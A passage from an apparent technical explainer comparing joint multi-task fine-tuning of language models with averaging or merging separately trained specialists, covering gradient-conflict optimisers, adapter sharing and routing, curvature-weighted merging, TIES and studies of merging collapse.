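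They also tried using the extra computation for a larger model. Computing separate task gradients cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. A model with four times as many layers, trained with a plain weighted sum of the task losses, ran at about the same reduced speed and did better than the smaller model at every trade-off between the languages.

### What defenders replied

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) shows theoretically that minimising a weighted sum of task losses can miss some of the best trade-offs between tasks. For example, suppose a model can reach only three combinations of maths and chat loss: (0.2, 1.0), (1.0, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.7). If the weights sum to 1, the balanced model always has a weighted loss of 0.7, while at least one of the others has a weighted loss of 0.6 or less. Minimising the weighted sum therefore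 never selects the balanced model, although neither of the others beats it on both tasks.

Hu and colleagues proved that such gaps are common in linear networks whose shared layer is narrower than the number of tasks. They then trained a network with one shared unit on three prediction tasks from a robot-arm dataset, using 100,000 random sets of task weights. The results clustered around models that did well on one or two tasks. Two versions of MGDA found balanced models in the region that the weighted sums had missed.

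But if the shared layer is at least as wide as the number of tasks, a linear network can fit every task as well as possible at once, and any positive task weights will do. Hu and colleagues say the same holds for nonlinear networks that are wide enough. Their objection therefore applies when the tasks compete for too little shared capacity, which the company can also address by raising the adapter's rank. They say explicitly that they are not refuting the experiments of Xin and colleagues and that their results cover only linear models with the same inputs for every task.

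### Tests from 2026

Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence for special optimisers in *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*. They fine-tuned four language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 1,630 conversations and reasoning problems, translated into eight languages, and treated each language as a task. PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad all beat equal weighting with balanced batches on every model, by 0.8 to 1.8 points. In a separate translation experiment, the best of the three beat that baseline by 3.4 to 4.1 points when translating into English.

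Hoang and colleagues resolve conflicts in one block of the gradient at a time, which also saves memory. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, handling the whole gradient at once raised peak memory from 60.5 to 85.9 gigabytes, while working block by block needed 61.3 gigabytes and scored about as well. On one Llama model, working block by block lengthened training from 0.6 hours to 0.7 or 0.8.

Hoang and colleagues' comparison lacks the tuning that Xin and colleagues would look for. They used fixed learning rates for each model family, trained for three epochs, scored the final checkpoint and did not sweep the language weights. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the eight-language average from 68.4 to 67.6, while the best special optimiser raised it to 69.5. Some of that gain may come from doing less damage to what the model already knew, which fewer epochs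 or a lower learning rate might also achieve. That can't explain the translation results for Llama-3-8B, whose score into English rose from 44.0 before fine-tuning to 82.0 with balanced equal weights and 85.8 with MGDA.

*Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports little or no benefit from reducing gradient conflict in a model that handles both text and images. The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch to answer questions about coloured grids and to produce grids from descriptions. Averaged over three data mixes and three seeds, mean accuracy on the two tasks was 0.814 with the plain sum of the task gradients, 0.820 with PCGrad, 0.818 with CAGrad and 0.694 with MGDA. In further runs, removing progressively more of the conflict from the gradients barely changed the trade-off between the tasks.

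MGDA probably did badly because it uses the shortest weighted average of the task gradients, which lies close to the shortest gradient. The gradient for the grid-producing task, which the model had already mastered, was about 1/250 as long as the other, so MGDA gave it nearly all the weight. MGDA scored 1.000 on that task and 0.389 on questions, where the plain sum scored 0.630.

*Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) attributes a similar null result to the angle between the gradients. When two gradients are nearly orthogonal, PCGrad has almost nothing to remove, so it behaves like plain addition and leaves any difference in their lengths unchanged. *Multi-Task Learning for Heterogeneous Prediction from Video Game State with Transfer Learning* (2026) found that PCGrad performed slightly better than equal weights but was much slower to train. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference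 in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes these methods as largely untested for reinforcement fine-tuning of language models.

Recent experiments on language models favour special optimisers over equal weights, but none compares them with a tuned weighted sum on a large language model. The company should sweep the weights first, then try projection if the gradients clearly conflict and differ a lot in length. Projection also helped Kang's network, where measured conflict was close to zero, so a single run is worth trying if memory allows.

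### Giving tasks their own parameters

If no weighting works, the tasks may need different values for the same parameters. The company can then stop sharing some of the parameters between tasks. Giving each task its own adapter amounts to training them separately again, so the tasks can't interfere with or help each other.

A compromise adds a shared adapter and a private one to the frozen matrix W:

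weights for task t = W + BₛAₛ + BₜAₜ

All tasks train the shared pair Bₛ and Aₛ, but only chat examples train the chat pair. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a shared adapter of rank 8 and three private adapters of rank 4 have 163,840 parameters in total, compared with 196,608 for three separate adapters of rank 8. The ranks determine how much the tasks share. If a private adapter is large, it can learn its whole task, leaving little for the shared adapter to learn.

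Both designs require a task label for every request. Routing to experts removes that requirement. The model holds several small modules, and a router, itself a small trained layer, looks at the input and decides how much of each to use. In ALoRA, the design of Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, the modules are several A matrices that feed one shared B:

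output = Wx + B(w₁A₁x + w₂A₂x + w₃A₃x)

Here x is the input to the layer, and the router uses it to compute the positive weights w₁ to w₃, which add up to one. This kind of router learns from the training loss, so its modules don't necessarily correspond to maths, code and chat.

An earlier design, HydraLoRA, did the reverse, sharing A and keeping several B's, because A matrices trained on different tasks are similar. Ban and Ji trained adapters on classification and summarisation and found that the A's are similar only when they start from the same random values. A barely changes during training, while B changes a lot. Sharing A also produced more gradient conflicts than sharing B, and much smaller gradients for the shared matrix.

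On LLaMA2-7B, ALoRA scored 0.68 points higher than HydraLoRA on a word-overlap measure. Its mean relative loss against models fine-tuned on single tasks was 1.94 percentage points smaller than HydraLoRA's, so balance across tasks improved more than the average score. Both designs use routing, so these figures don't measure what routing adds to a single shared adapter.

Yu and colleagues' results on the 20 CIFAR-100 tasks suggest that routing can add more than projection (PCGrad) does. Separate networks reached 67.7% accuracy, one shared network with PCGrad 71%, a routed network 74.7%, and a routed network with PCGrad 77.5%. The 74.7% figure comes from earlier work, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that routing and projection can be combined.

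With a router, the company no longer has one set of model weights to deploy. The router's weights depend on the input, so each request in effect runs on a different matrix, and the company can't compute B(w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + w₃A₃) once, add it to W and deploy an ordinary model. It has to store the modules, run the router in production and check that it sends requests to the right place. A wrong choice can make answers much worse, as Laskar and colleagues found when a chatbot specialist answered other kinds of request. Private adapters have the same problem if the company has to guess the task label.

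A routed model can match the specialists even if no single fixed set of weights can do all three tasks, so the company shouldn't use its score as the joint score when computing the joint gap. The company should report that score separately, next to the specialists' scores, because the routed model and the specialists are deployed in similar ways.

### When to stop

Every joint run processes about as many examples as the three specialists together, and the company already has the specialists. Five repair attempts therefore cost roughly five times as much training as the alternative did. It should set a limit before it starts:

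1. Write down the lowest acceptable score for each task and the number of joint runs to pay for, say six.
2. Use the first three on task weights, and the fourth on a different learning rate at the best weight.
3. If raising the chat weight still costs the other tasks too much, use the fifth on a higher adapter rank and the sixth on gradient projection.
4. Repeat the best candidate with two more seeds. If its average misses any of the minimum scores, abandon joint training.

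The company can stop sooner if two runs in a row improve the worst task by less than the usual variation between seeds. In the invented sweep, raising the chat weight from 1/2 to 2/3 gained 3 points on chat but lost 6 on maths and 5 on code. Testing weights between those two is unlikely to help much, so the company should try the higher rank next.

If a company abandons joint training and can serve several adapters, it should use the specialists and focus on routing requests correctly. If it must deploy a single set of weights, it can still average the specialists and evaluate the result.

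## What a loss under joint training implies for averaging

The company's joint model scores 43 on chat, where its specialist scores 50. If the company must deploy a single set of weights, it needs to know whether averaging the specialists could recover any of those 7 points. That depends on why the joint run lost them. The examples below show this with models that have only one or two weights, so the best weights can be worked out by hand. They cover only maths and chat, and they use training losses, so lower is better.

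### When both tasks depend on the same weight

Suppose the model has a single weight θ, and the two training losses are:

maths loss = ½ · 9(θ − 1)²

chat loss = ½ (θ + 1)²

The maths specialist ends up at θ = 1 and the chat specialist at θ = −1, each with zero loss. The maths loss has a curvature (second derivative) of 9. Moving one unit away from the maths specialist raises the maths loss by 4.5, while moving one unit away from the chat specialist raises the chat loss by only 0.5.

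The optimum for equally weighted joint training is where the two gradients cancel, so 9(θ − 1) + (θ + 1) = 0 and θ = 0.8.

| Model | θ | Maths loss | Chat loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths specialist | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Chat specialist | −1 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Joint optimum | 0.8 | 0.18 | 1.62 | 1.80 |
| Plain average | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

Joint training hurts chat far more than maths, but averaging does the opposite. Switching from joint training to averaging reduces the chat loss from 1.62 to 0.5 but raises the maths loss from 0.18 to 4.5. Using the joint losses to predict which task would suffer more from averaging would therefore have given the wrong answer. The total loss nearly triples, and the average is a worse compromise than the maths specialist alone.

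The plain average is halfway between the specialists no matter how steeply each loss rises. Weighting each specialist by the curvature of its loss instead gives the joint optimum, (9 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) / (9 + 1) = 0.8.

### When each task uses its own weights

Now the model has two weights, x and y, both zero after pretraining. The maths loss is ½(x − 1)² and the chat loss is ½(y − 1)². The maths task vector is (1, 0) and the chat task vector is (0, 1). Their sum, (1, 1), solves both tasks. Joint training also ends there, with a joint loss of zero.

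The mean is (½, ½), where each task's loss is 1/8, a quarter of its loss before fine-tuning. The tasks don't conflict, and averaging does worse here only because it halves each change, an effect known as dilution. With T such tasks, (1 − 1/T)² of each task's original loss remains after averaging, which is 44% for three tasks and 77% for eight.

The company can easily test for dilution by multiplying its mean task vector by numbers between 1 and 3, where 3 gives the sum, and scoring each version on validation data. If the scores recover, dilution was part of the problem. In the one-weight example, if the pretrained weight was 0, the task vectors are +1 and −1, so their mean is zero and scaling it would do nothing.

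The scale can matter a lot. In *Model Merging on Loss Landscape*, Lu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) merged image classifiers fine-tuned on eight tasks. One method they used adds up the main components of each task vector. Its accuracy was 63.0% when they multiplied the sum by 0.2 and 82.2% when they multiplied it by 0.7.

Two tasks can change the same weights without conflicting. In McClendon's experiments on app errands, the specialists had changed many of the same weights, yet their task vectors were nearly orthogonal, with cosines of 0.06 to 0.10. For example, suppose the maths loss is ½(x + y − 2)² and the chat loss is ½(x − y − 2)². Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent takes the maths specialist to (1, 1) and the chat specialist to (1, −1). The specialists move y in opposite directions, but adding their changes gives (2, 0), which solves both tasks.

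But orthogonal task vectors don't guarantee this. Suppose the maths loss is ½[(x − 1)² + y²] and the chat loss is ½[x² + (y − 1)²]. The task vectors are again (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the sum gives each task a loss of ½, the same as the pretrained model's. The mean gives each a loss of ¼ and is the joint optimum. The sum works only if each task's loss is flat along the other task's vector.

### Weighting by curvature

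The same reasoning works for any number of weights. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, derive it in three steps:

1. Approximate each task's loss by a quadratic with its minimum at that task's specialist θᵢ. Its gradient is then Hᵢ(θ − θᵢ), where the Hessian Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature in every direction.
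2. At the joint optimum the weighted gradients cancel: w₁H₁(θ − θ₁) + w₂H₂(θ − θ₂) = 0.
3. Solve for θ:

joint optimum = (w₁H₁ + w₂H₂)⁻¹ (w₁H₁θ₁ + w₂H₂θ₂)

If the two Hessians are equal, they cancel, and the formula reduces to the ordinary weighted average w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂. If they differ, the formula can weight the two models differently in different directions. In the example with separate weights, only the maths loss curves along x and only the chat loss curves along y, so the formula gives (1, 1), with no dilution.

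Lu and colleagues derive the same formula for any number of tasks and prove how much it improves on plain averaging. The improvement is zero if all the tasks have the same curvature, all the specialists are the same, or curvature is uncorrelated with where the specialists lie. In the one-weight example, the improvement is 3.2, the difference between totals of 5.0 and 1.8.

Zangooei and colleagues compared joint training with averaging for small judge models, which decide whether a response meets a criterion such as being free of hallucinations. The judges' main task was to assess one response at a time, and the extra training task was to pick which of two responses met the criterion. The researchers built each pair by writing a counterpart with the opposite label to an existing example, so both tasks required the same distinction. Averaged over six criteria, the joint model scored 90.4 on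 a 100-point scale and the single-response specialist scored 87.9. A weighted average of the single-response and pairwise specialists scored 86.6 with three quarters of the weight on the single-response specialist, and 83.4 with equal weights.

They take a gap between joint training and averaging as evidence that the two tasks' curvatures differ. That follows only if the losses are quadratic, the specialists have reached their optima, and the adapters' limited rank doesn't matter. They also measured variation by running each trained model ten times, which doesn't measure how much a new training seed would change the result.

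The full Hessian of a language model is too large to compute, since a model with 8 billion weights has a Hessian with 8 billion squared entries. Fisher weighting, a common shortcut, keeps one number per weight, the average squared gradient on the specialist's own data. Results are mixed. On the eight image tasks it scored 53.9%, against 65.3% for plain averaging, and it was also worse on two larger models. *Fishers for Free?* (2025), which also merged models from eight datasets, found it clearly better than plain averaging. *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (2025) avoids the extra pass over the data by reusing the squared-gradient averages that the Adam optimiser already keeps during training.

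A method that describes curvature with one number per weight can miss how weights interact. In the example where both specialists changed x and y, each loss has a curvature of 1 along x and 1 along y, and the curvatures differ only in how x and y interact. Such a method therefore treats the tasks as identical and returns the plain average, (1, 0), which leaves both tasks with a loss of ½. Lu and colleagues capture some of these interactions by estimating curvature only within the directions that the specialists moved. Their method scored 83.3% on the smallest model, against 82.2% for the same method without curvature, and the two scored almost the same on the largest. In theory, curvature explains the gap between averaging and joint training very well, but correcting for it has so far recovered little of that gap.

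### What no average can do

F(θ) is the weighted sum of the training losses. The joint optimum is by definition the θ with the lowest F. Averaging, like any merging method that produces one ordinary set of weights, gives some value of θ, so the merged model's F can't be lower. If the joint optimum's total training loss is 2 units above the specialists' total, the loss of every such merged model is at least that far above it.

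A loss under joint training implies at most a minimum for the average's loss. It doesn't imply a maximum, because in the dilution example the joint optimum loses nothing and the mean still loses. The minimum also comes from the best possible joint model, while the company has only the model that its run produced. Averaging can therefore beat a joint run, but only for one of four reasons.

The joint run may have missed its optimum because it stopped too early or used a poor learning rate. The company can check by adding up the averaged model's training losses on the three tasks. If the total is lower than the joint model's, the joint run did miss its optimum, and the company can continue joint training from the averaged weights.

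With adapters, a loss under joint training may not imply a loss under averaging for another reason. The product BA of a rank-8 adapter has rank at most 8, but the average of three such products can have rank 24, so the averaged model can lie outside the set of models that a joint rank-8 run could reach. A fair comparison would use a joint adapter of rank 24.

**Averaging generalises better.** The inequality applies to training loss, not to loss on new examples. Zangooei and colleagues show that averaging specialists partly cancels their random errors from limited data, so mixing in a little of a second specialist improves the first unless their errors are identical or zero. They use this to explain why merging had beaten joint training in earlier work on judges with separately collected data. But joint training pools the same data, and if the losses are quadratic with equal curvature, the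 joint model is the average, including its errors. The argument therefore explains how an average can beat a specialist better than how it can beat a joint model.

*Model Merging via Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation* (2025) suggests the opposite. Its bound on a merged model's test loss includes a penalty for how much worse each specialist does on the other tasks than on its own, and the penalty vanishes for a jointly trained model. The penalty is large for a specialist that forgets the other tasks, like the chatbot model Laskar and colleagues tested on question answering.

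**Averaging can weight the tasks differently from joint training.** In the one-weight example, the plain average θ = 0 is also the joint optimum if maths has a weight of 0.1 and chat 0.9. An average that recovers chat performance may therefore do no more than a joint run with a higher chat weight would. With many model weights, the average usually isn't the joint optimum for any choice of task weights, so it is likely to give a worse trade-off between the tasks than the reweighted run.

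**The merged model keeps task-specific parts.** *Stay Unique, Stay Efficient* (2025) compares methods that produce one model with "personalized" methods that store some extra parameters for each task. The inequality doesn't apply to personalized methods because they don't use a single θ for all tasks. They need more memory and, like private adapters, a way to tell which task a request belongs to.

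Each cause of a joint loss leaves different room for averaging:

| Why the joint run lost | Can averaging do better? |
|---|---|
| Too little training | Yes, if the specialists had enough. A longer joint run may also fix it |
| The tasks need different values of the same weights | Not in total training loss. Averaging can move the loss to another task or add to it |
| One task outweighed the others | Yes, because each specialist trains undisturbed. Better task weights may do as well |
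| Too little shared capacity | With full fine-tuning, not in total training loss. With adapters, possibly, because the average can have a higher rank |
| Worse generalisation | Possibly. Only a test on new examples can show it |
| Inputs that don't identify the task | Not reliably, because the averaged model has to guess the task too |

The company can never be certain that it has found the joint optimum. But if several well-tuned joint runs level off at about the same training loss, well above the specialists' losses, then averaging the specialists probably won't recover all of their gains.

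A joint model is therefore a better reference point for judging an average than the specialists are, because a single model may be unable to match the specialists' scores. On a larger image model, *HR-Merge* reports 94.1 for the specialists, 93.5 for joint training and 92.55 for its merged model. The merged model thus had only about a point left to gain to match joint training, compared with 3.7 points on the smaller model.

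A jointly trained model is not a neutral reference for merged models, because it also learns from the other tasks' examples. In the merging experiments of Khan and colleagues, joint training achieved about 120% of the specialists' gains, while the best merge that wasn't tuned on the test items achieved 64%. Some of that difference comes from knowledge that no specialist had.

### Averaging as one round of federated learning

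Tao, Mason and colleagues (2024), in *Task Arithmetic Through The Lens Of One-Shot Federated Learning*, extend the match between averaging and one long round of federated averaging to any scale. After the round, the server's model is

θ₀ + (β/T) × (the sum of the changes θₜ − θ₀)

where β is the server's step size and T the number of clients. Task arithmetic computes θ₀ + λ × (the sum of the task vectors). A client's change is its task vector, so the two agree whenever λ = β/T. With β = 1 the result is the mean, and with β = T it is the sum. This is pure algebra and holds for any loss and any optimiser.

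Its use is that existing theorems about federated averaging also apply to merging. Tao and colleagues borrow one for the mean, which assumes that every loss is convex (bowl-shaped), with curvature at most H, and that each task takes K steps of gradient descent at the same learning rate. Up to constant factors, the average's expected loss exceeds that of the joint optimum by at most:

HB² + (Hσ²B⁴/K)^(1/3) + σB/√(TK) + (Hζ²B⁴)^(1/3)

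Here B bounds the distance from the pretrained weights to the joint optimum, σ² is the noise in the gradients, and ζ² is the average squared length of the task gradients at the joint optimum. The two terms with σ shrink as the specialists train longer, but the other two don't. A better pretrained model reduces all four terms because it makes B smaller.

The limit on how bad the average can be depends on joint training through ζ². In the one-weight example, the gradients at θ = 0.8 are −1.8 and +1.8, so ζ² is 3.24. In the example with separate weights, both gradients are zero at (1, 1), so ζ² is zero. For convex losses, ζ² is zero exactly when every task reaches its own minimum loss at the joint optimum. A joint optimum that hurts some tasks therefore raises the limit.

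But this is only an upper bound. In the example where both losses curve equally in all directions, the gradients at the joint optimum aren't zero, but the average is still the joint optimum. The HB² term covers the opposite case, where the tasks lose nothing at the joint optimum but a single round of averaging still does worse. With R rounds, this term falls to HB²/R, and *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough* (2026) reports that repeated merging lowers the total loss.

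Tao and colleagues also consider specialists trained with different settings. If one specialist's learning rate is ten times higher than another's for the same number of steps, its task counts roughly ten times as much in the average. They tested this with eight image tasks, merging every combination of two or more. When they tuned the learning rate and number of steps separately for each task, the merge of all eight kept 67.3% of the specialists' accuracy on average. Specialists trained with identical settings kept 77.3%, and they merged better in 92% of the 247 combinations. This problem doesn't arise in joint training, so the joint run's score can't be used to predict it.

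Language models show the same imbalance. Tao and colleagues merged three public 13-billion-parameter models that cover the company's own tasks. The task vectors had lengths of 142.6 for instruction following, 52.6 for maths and 5.05 for code. The code vector was so short because the code model was trained with an adapter method that changes the weights less. In a plain average, the code change is tiny next to the instruction-following change. The company can avoid part of this imbalance by training its specialists with the same method and settings, and it should compare the lengths of the task vectors before merging.

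Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the bound is a guide to what matters but can't predict a score. Without convexity, Tao and colleagues can only limit how steep the loss is at the average. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) also object, in *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*, that such theory implies longer separate training always helps, whereas some of their averaged image models got worse after a certain number of steps. They explain this by adding a generalisation error that grows with the number of steps. That error may be part of the reason, but the one-weight example behaves the same way without any difference between training and test data.

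### What joint training does that averaging misses

The table shows the one-weight example, starting from θ = 0 and using plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1. The joint run uses the mean of the two gradients at each step. Each separate run uses only its own gradient, and the table gives the average of the two runs' weights.

| Steps | Joint θ | Averaged θ | Joint total loss | Averaged total loss |
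|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 2.60 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 1.80 | 3.07 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 1.80 | 3.76 |
| Many | 0.80 | 0 | 1.80 | 5.00 |

Joint training and averaging differ from the second step, when each specialist computes its gradient at its own weights. The maths specialist gets close to θ = 1 almost immediately, while the chat specialist moves slowly towards −1, which gradually moves the average away from the joint optimum.

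Lu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *FEDHCA2*, describe this difference in a theorem. They study clients that learn different image tasks with a shared type of encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into features. The proof, in the supplement to *FEDHCA2* (2024), goes as follows:

1. Start the joint run and all the clients from the same weights, and give them the same batches of data.
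2. Approximate each later gradient as the gradient at the starting weights plus the Hessian times the distance moved so far.
3. In the joint run, that distance includes the earlier steps of every task. On a client, it includes only the client's own steps.
4. Subtract the clients' combined change from the joint run's change. The terms in the learning rate η cancel. What remains is η² times a sum of products Hᵢgⱼ, the curvature of one task times the gradient of another.
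5. Average over random batch orders and pair up the products. Hᵢgⱼ + Hⱼgᵢ is the gradient of the inner product of gᵢ and gⱼ.

The remaining term has a positive sign, so it moves the joint model's weights in the direction that increases the inner products between task gradients. Joint training therefore makes a small extra move towards weights where the tasks conflict less, and averaging leaves out this move.

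The mean of N clients' changes carries a factor of 1/N, which the proof drops because the optimiser can rescale the learning rate. The theorem therefore applies to the sum of the clients' changes, not their mean. In the one-weight example, the inner product of the gradients is 9(θ − 1)(θ + 1), which has zero derivative at θ = 0, so the theorem predicts no difference between the summed changes and joint training. After two steps, the sum of the separate changes is 0.8, the same as a joint run on the summed loss at the same learning rate. The mean of the changes is 0.4, whereas a joint run on the mean loss reaches 0.6.

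If the factor is kept, the extra move also depends on each task's curvature. For full-batch gradient descent, the move then reduces the squared differences between the task gradients, and it is zero if all the tasks have the same curvature. *Model Merging* (2026) also attributes the divergence between merging and joint training to differences in curvature between the task losses.

Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, prove a closely related result for task arithmetic at any scale, with a gap that grows with η² after the first full-batch step. Their main formula has the sign of the gap reversed, as their lemma and the example above show. They also found that image classifiers merged after one ordinary epoch of training did about as well as those merged after training to convergence. The company can try this with no extra training by saving each specialist's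 early checkpoints and averaging those as well.

The approximations hold only while the weights have moved a short way, and thousands of fine-tuning steps may break them. All these proofs also assume plain gradient descent, but the experiments in *FEDHCA2* used AdamW, which rescales each weight's step. The theorem there covers only the encoder, because each client keeps its own output layers. The alignment effect may also depend on how one trains. In *Implicit Gradient Alignment in Distributed and Federated Learning*, Dandi, Barba and Jaggi (2021) trace it to the use of different small batches one after another and find it absent with large ones. Even where the effect is present, the theorem gives only the direction in which the joint run moves, not how much that movement changes accuracy.

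## Merging separately fine-tuned models

Building a merged model takes very little computation, because it only involves adding and scaling weights. Most of the work is in preparing the specialists and testing the result. For the company, the whole procedure looks like this:

1. Choose one pretrained checkpoint, down to the exact version, and start all three specialists from it. Task vectors that start from different checkpoints don't add up to anything meaningful.
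2. Fine-tune the specialists with the same method, learning rate and number of steps, and save several checkpoints of each.
3. Subtract the pretrained weights to get the task vectors, multiplying B by A first if the specialists are adapters. Compare the vectors' lengths.
4. Build several candidates from the same vectors, such as the mean, the sum, a few scales in between and a merge that resolves disagreements in sign.
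5. Score every candidate on validation data for all three tasks, next to the pretrained model, the specialists and the joint model if there is one.
6. Discard the candidates that miss the lowest acceptable score on any task, pick the best of the rest, and score it once on the test sets.
7. Read some of its answers on each task.

### Adding task vectors, and TIES

The simplest way to merge the models is task arithmetic (*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*), which adds λ times the sum of the task vectors to the pretrained weights. For three tasks, λ = 1/3 gives the plain average. Song and Zheng point out that addition relies on the task vectors occupying nearly orthogonal subspaces, so that each task's change does not interfere with the others. If fine-tuning moves a weight in opposite directions for two tasks, the changes partly cancel.

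*TIES-Merging* (2023) introduced a popular way to limit this cancelling:

1. Trim each task vector by keeping its largest changes and setting the rest to zero.
2. Vote on a sign for each weight. Add up the changes that are left, and let the sign of the total win, so larger changes count for more.
3. Average only the changes that have the winning sign, ignoring the zeros.
4. Multiply the result by a scale λ and add it to the pretrained weights.

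Here is an invented example with four weights, where trimming keeps the two largest changes in each vector:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths change | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.05 |
| Code change | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| Chat change | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Plain average | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.03 |
| Sum | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| TIES with λ = 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |

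On weight 3, trimming removes the small maths and code changes, so the chat change survives in full, whereas the plain average would have cut it to a third. On weight 1, the changes add up to +0.1, so TIES keeps the positive sign even though two of the three specialists moved the weight down. It ignores those two changes and applies the whole maths change. This avoids cancelling, but if chat needs a lower value there, TIES hurts it more than the plain average would.

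### When merging fails

Cao and colleagues measure the damage with the merging loss, the relative change from a specialist's score to the merged model's score on the same task:

merging loss = (merged score / specialist score − 1) × 100%

In the company's invented example, the averaged model's merging losses are −10% on maths, −17% on code and −20% on chat. Merging loss ignores how good the pretrained model already was. If that model scored 70 on maths, the specialist 80 and the averaged model 72, the loss is only 10%, but the merge has kept just a fifth of what the specialist learned. Merging collapse refers to merges in which the specialists' abilities do not survive.

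In one study, researchers fine-tuned eight pretrained models, ranging from about 300 million to 14 billion parameters, separately on each of eight tasks from the GLUE language benchmark. This gave 64 specialists. For each pretrained model, they merged its eight specialists using five methods: plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and SLERP. DARE randomly drops most of the weight changes made by fine-tuning and scales up the rest, and SLERP interpolates between models along an arc instead of a straight line. They also merged 25 random groups of eight public adapters for Mistral-7B, using only plain averaging, task arithmetic and TIES.

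Averaged over the eight GLUE tasks, every merge lost at least 13% of the specialists' performance. Four of the methods lost up to 34%, and DARE lost up to 66%. In about two thirds of the adapter groups, at least one task lost more than 30%, and only one group stayed within 10% of its specialists.

These averages combine small losses on some tasks with much larger losses on a few others. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, plain averaging reduced performance by 1.6% on film-review sentiment and 2.0% on RTE (judging whether one sentence follows from another), but by 28% on QQP (judging whether two questions mean the same thing) and 75% on WNLI. The mean loss over the eight tasks was 17.4%, or 9.2% without WNLI.

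In WNLI, the model reads a sentence with a pronoun and decides whether a second sentence, with the pronoun replaced by a name or noun, follows from it. Guessing between the two possible answers scores about 50%. The specialist scored 78.9% and the averaged model 19.7%.

The WNLI test set was tiny. Every WNLI score that Cao and colleagues list for the Qwen models corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 71, so the specialist presumably got 56 right and the averaged model 14. Each question is worth 1.4 points, so the 2.8-point difference between plain averaging and task arithmetic is two questions, too few to rank the methods. The averaged model's collapse is real, though, since guessing would get about 35 right, give or take 4.

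A model that had just forgotten the task couldn't score that far below chance. If every answer the averaged model gave was one of the two allowed, reversing them all would make 57 right, one more than the specialist got. The model may still be able to tell the two cases apart but have the labels reversed. In the widely used Hugging Face copy of GLUE, the number 1 means "follows" in WNLI but "does not follow" in RTE and QNLI, two similar tasks in the same merge. The averaged model might have applied the RTE and QNLI labels to WNLI. It might also have given answers outside the allowed set, as must have happened with DARE, which scored 0.0 on two tasks. Reading a few dozen answers would show which explanation is right, which is the reason for the last step of the company's procedure.

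### Which tasks fail, and why

Cao and colleagues compared the effects of method and task using a one-way analysis of variance, which tests whether average losses differ between groups by more than the spread within the groups would produce. Grouping the GLUE losses by task gave a p-value of about 10⁻³⁶, and grouping them by method gave 0.575. For the adapters, the p-values were about 10⁻⁷ by task and 0.987 by method. Cao and colleagues conclude that the tasks are incompatible and that better merging methods won't help much.

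The first half of the result is convincing because the same tasks failed repeatedly. But the test is poor at detecting differences between methods because it counts the huge differences between tasks as noise. On QNLI, the 3-billion-parameter model lost 8% with SLERP, 27% with TIES and 45% with DARE. On MRPC, where the task is to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases, TIES lost 7% and plain averaging lost 16%. The choice of method clearly matters for a given task, though no method is best on all of them.

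Three of the five methods (plain averaging, task arithmetic and SLERP) scored within three points of each other on every task, on all three Qwen models. Task arithmetic therefore probably used about the same scale as plain averaging, which keeps only an eighth of each specialist's change. Some of the loss may come from this dilution, which a larger scaling factor λ could reduce.

To find a measurement that predicts the losses, Cao and colleagues then merged all 28 pairs of the eight Qwen2.5-3B specialists and compared the losses with four measures of conflict between weights, such as the share of weights that two specialists moved in opposite directions and the cosine between their task vectors. None correlated significantly with the losses under any method, and the lowest p-value was 0.085.

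The difference in how two specialists represent the same inputs did correlate. The researchers ran both models in each pair on the same 40 examples, five per task, and measured the distance between their last-layer hidden states (the numbers a model computes just before choosing its output). The correlation had p-values of 0.001 to 0.006 for every method except DARE.

The p-values exaggerate the difference between hidden-state distance and conflict between weights as predictors. With 28 pairs, a two-sided p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59, and a p-value of 0.085 corresponds to about 0.33. Hidden-state distance is probably the better predictor, but the data don't show that conflict between weights is irrelevant. The pairs are also drawn from only eight models, so they are not independent.

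For merges of eight models, Cao and colleagues used the distances to compute a difficulty score for each task, which is high when a specialist's hidden states are unlike those of the other specialists. WNLI scored 4.9 and QQP 2.5, while the other six tasks scored 1.5 to 1.8. The score doesn't identify every task that averaging harms. In one adapter group it identified the worst task, which lost 76% under plain averaging, but two others that lost 30% and 40% had lower scores than a task that improved slightly.

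The company could still use the measurement as a warning, since it needs only the specialists and a few examples. If one specialist is far from the others, leaving it out of the merge may preserve the performance of the rest. In another adapter group, replacing the most difficult task with easier ones reduced the worst loss from 71% to 18 or 19%, partly because the replaced task was the one that had failed.

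### What the lower bound limits

Cao and colleagues explain the pattern with a theorem about hidden states. Suppose the maths specialist's hidden state on some input is 0 and the code specialist's is 4 (real hidden states have thousands of entries, but one is enough here). A merged model has one hidden state for that input, and wherever it lies, it is at least 2 away from one of the specialists. In general, if Δ is the root-mean-square distance between the two most distant specialists, then for at least one of them:

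mean squared distance from the merged model ≥ Δ²/4

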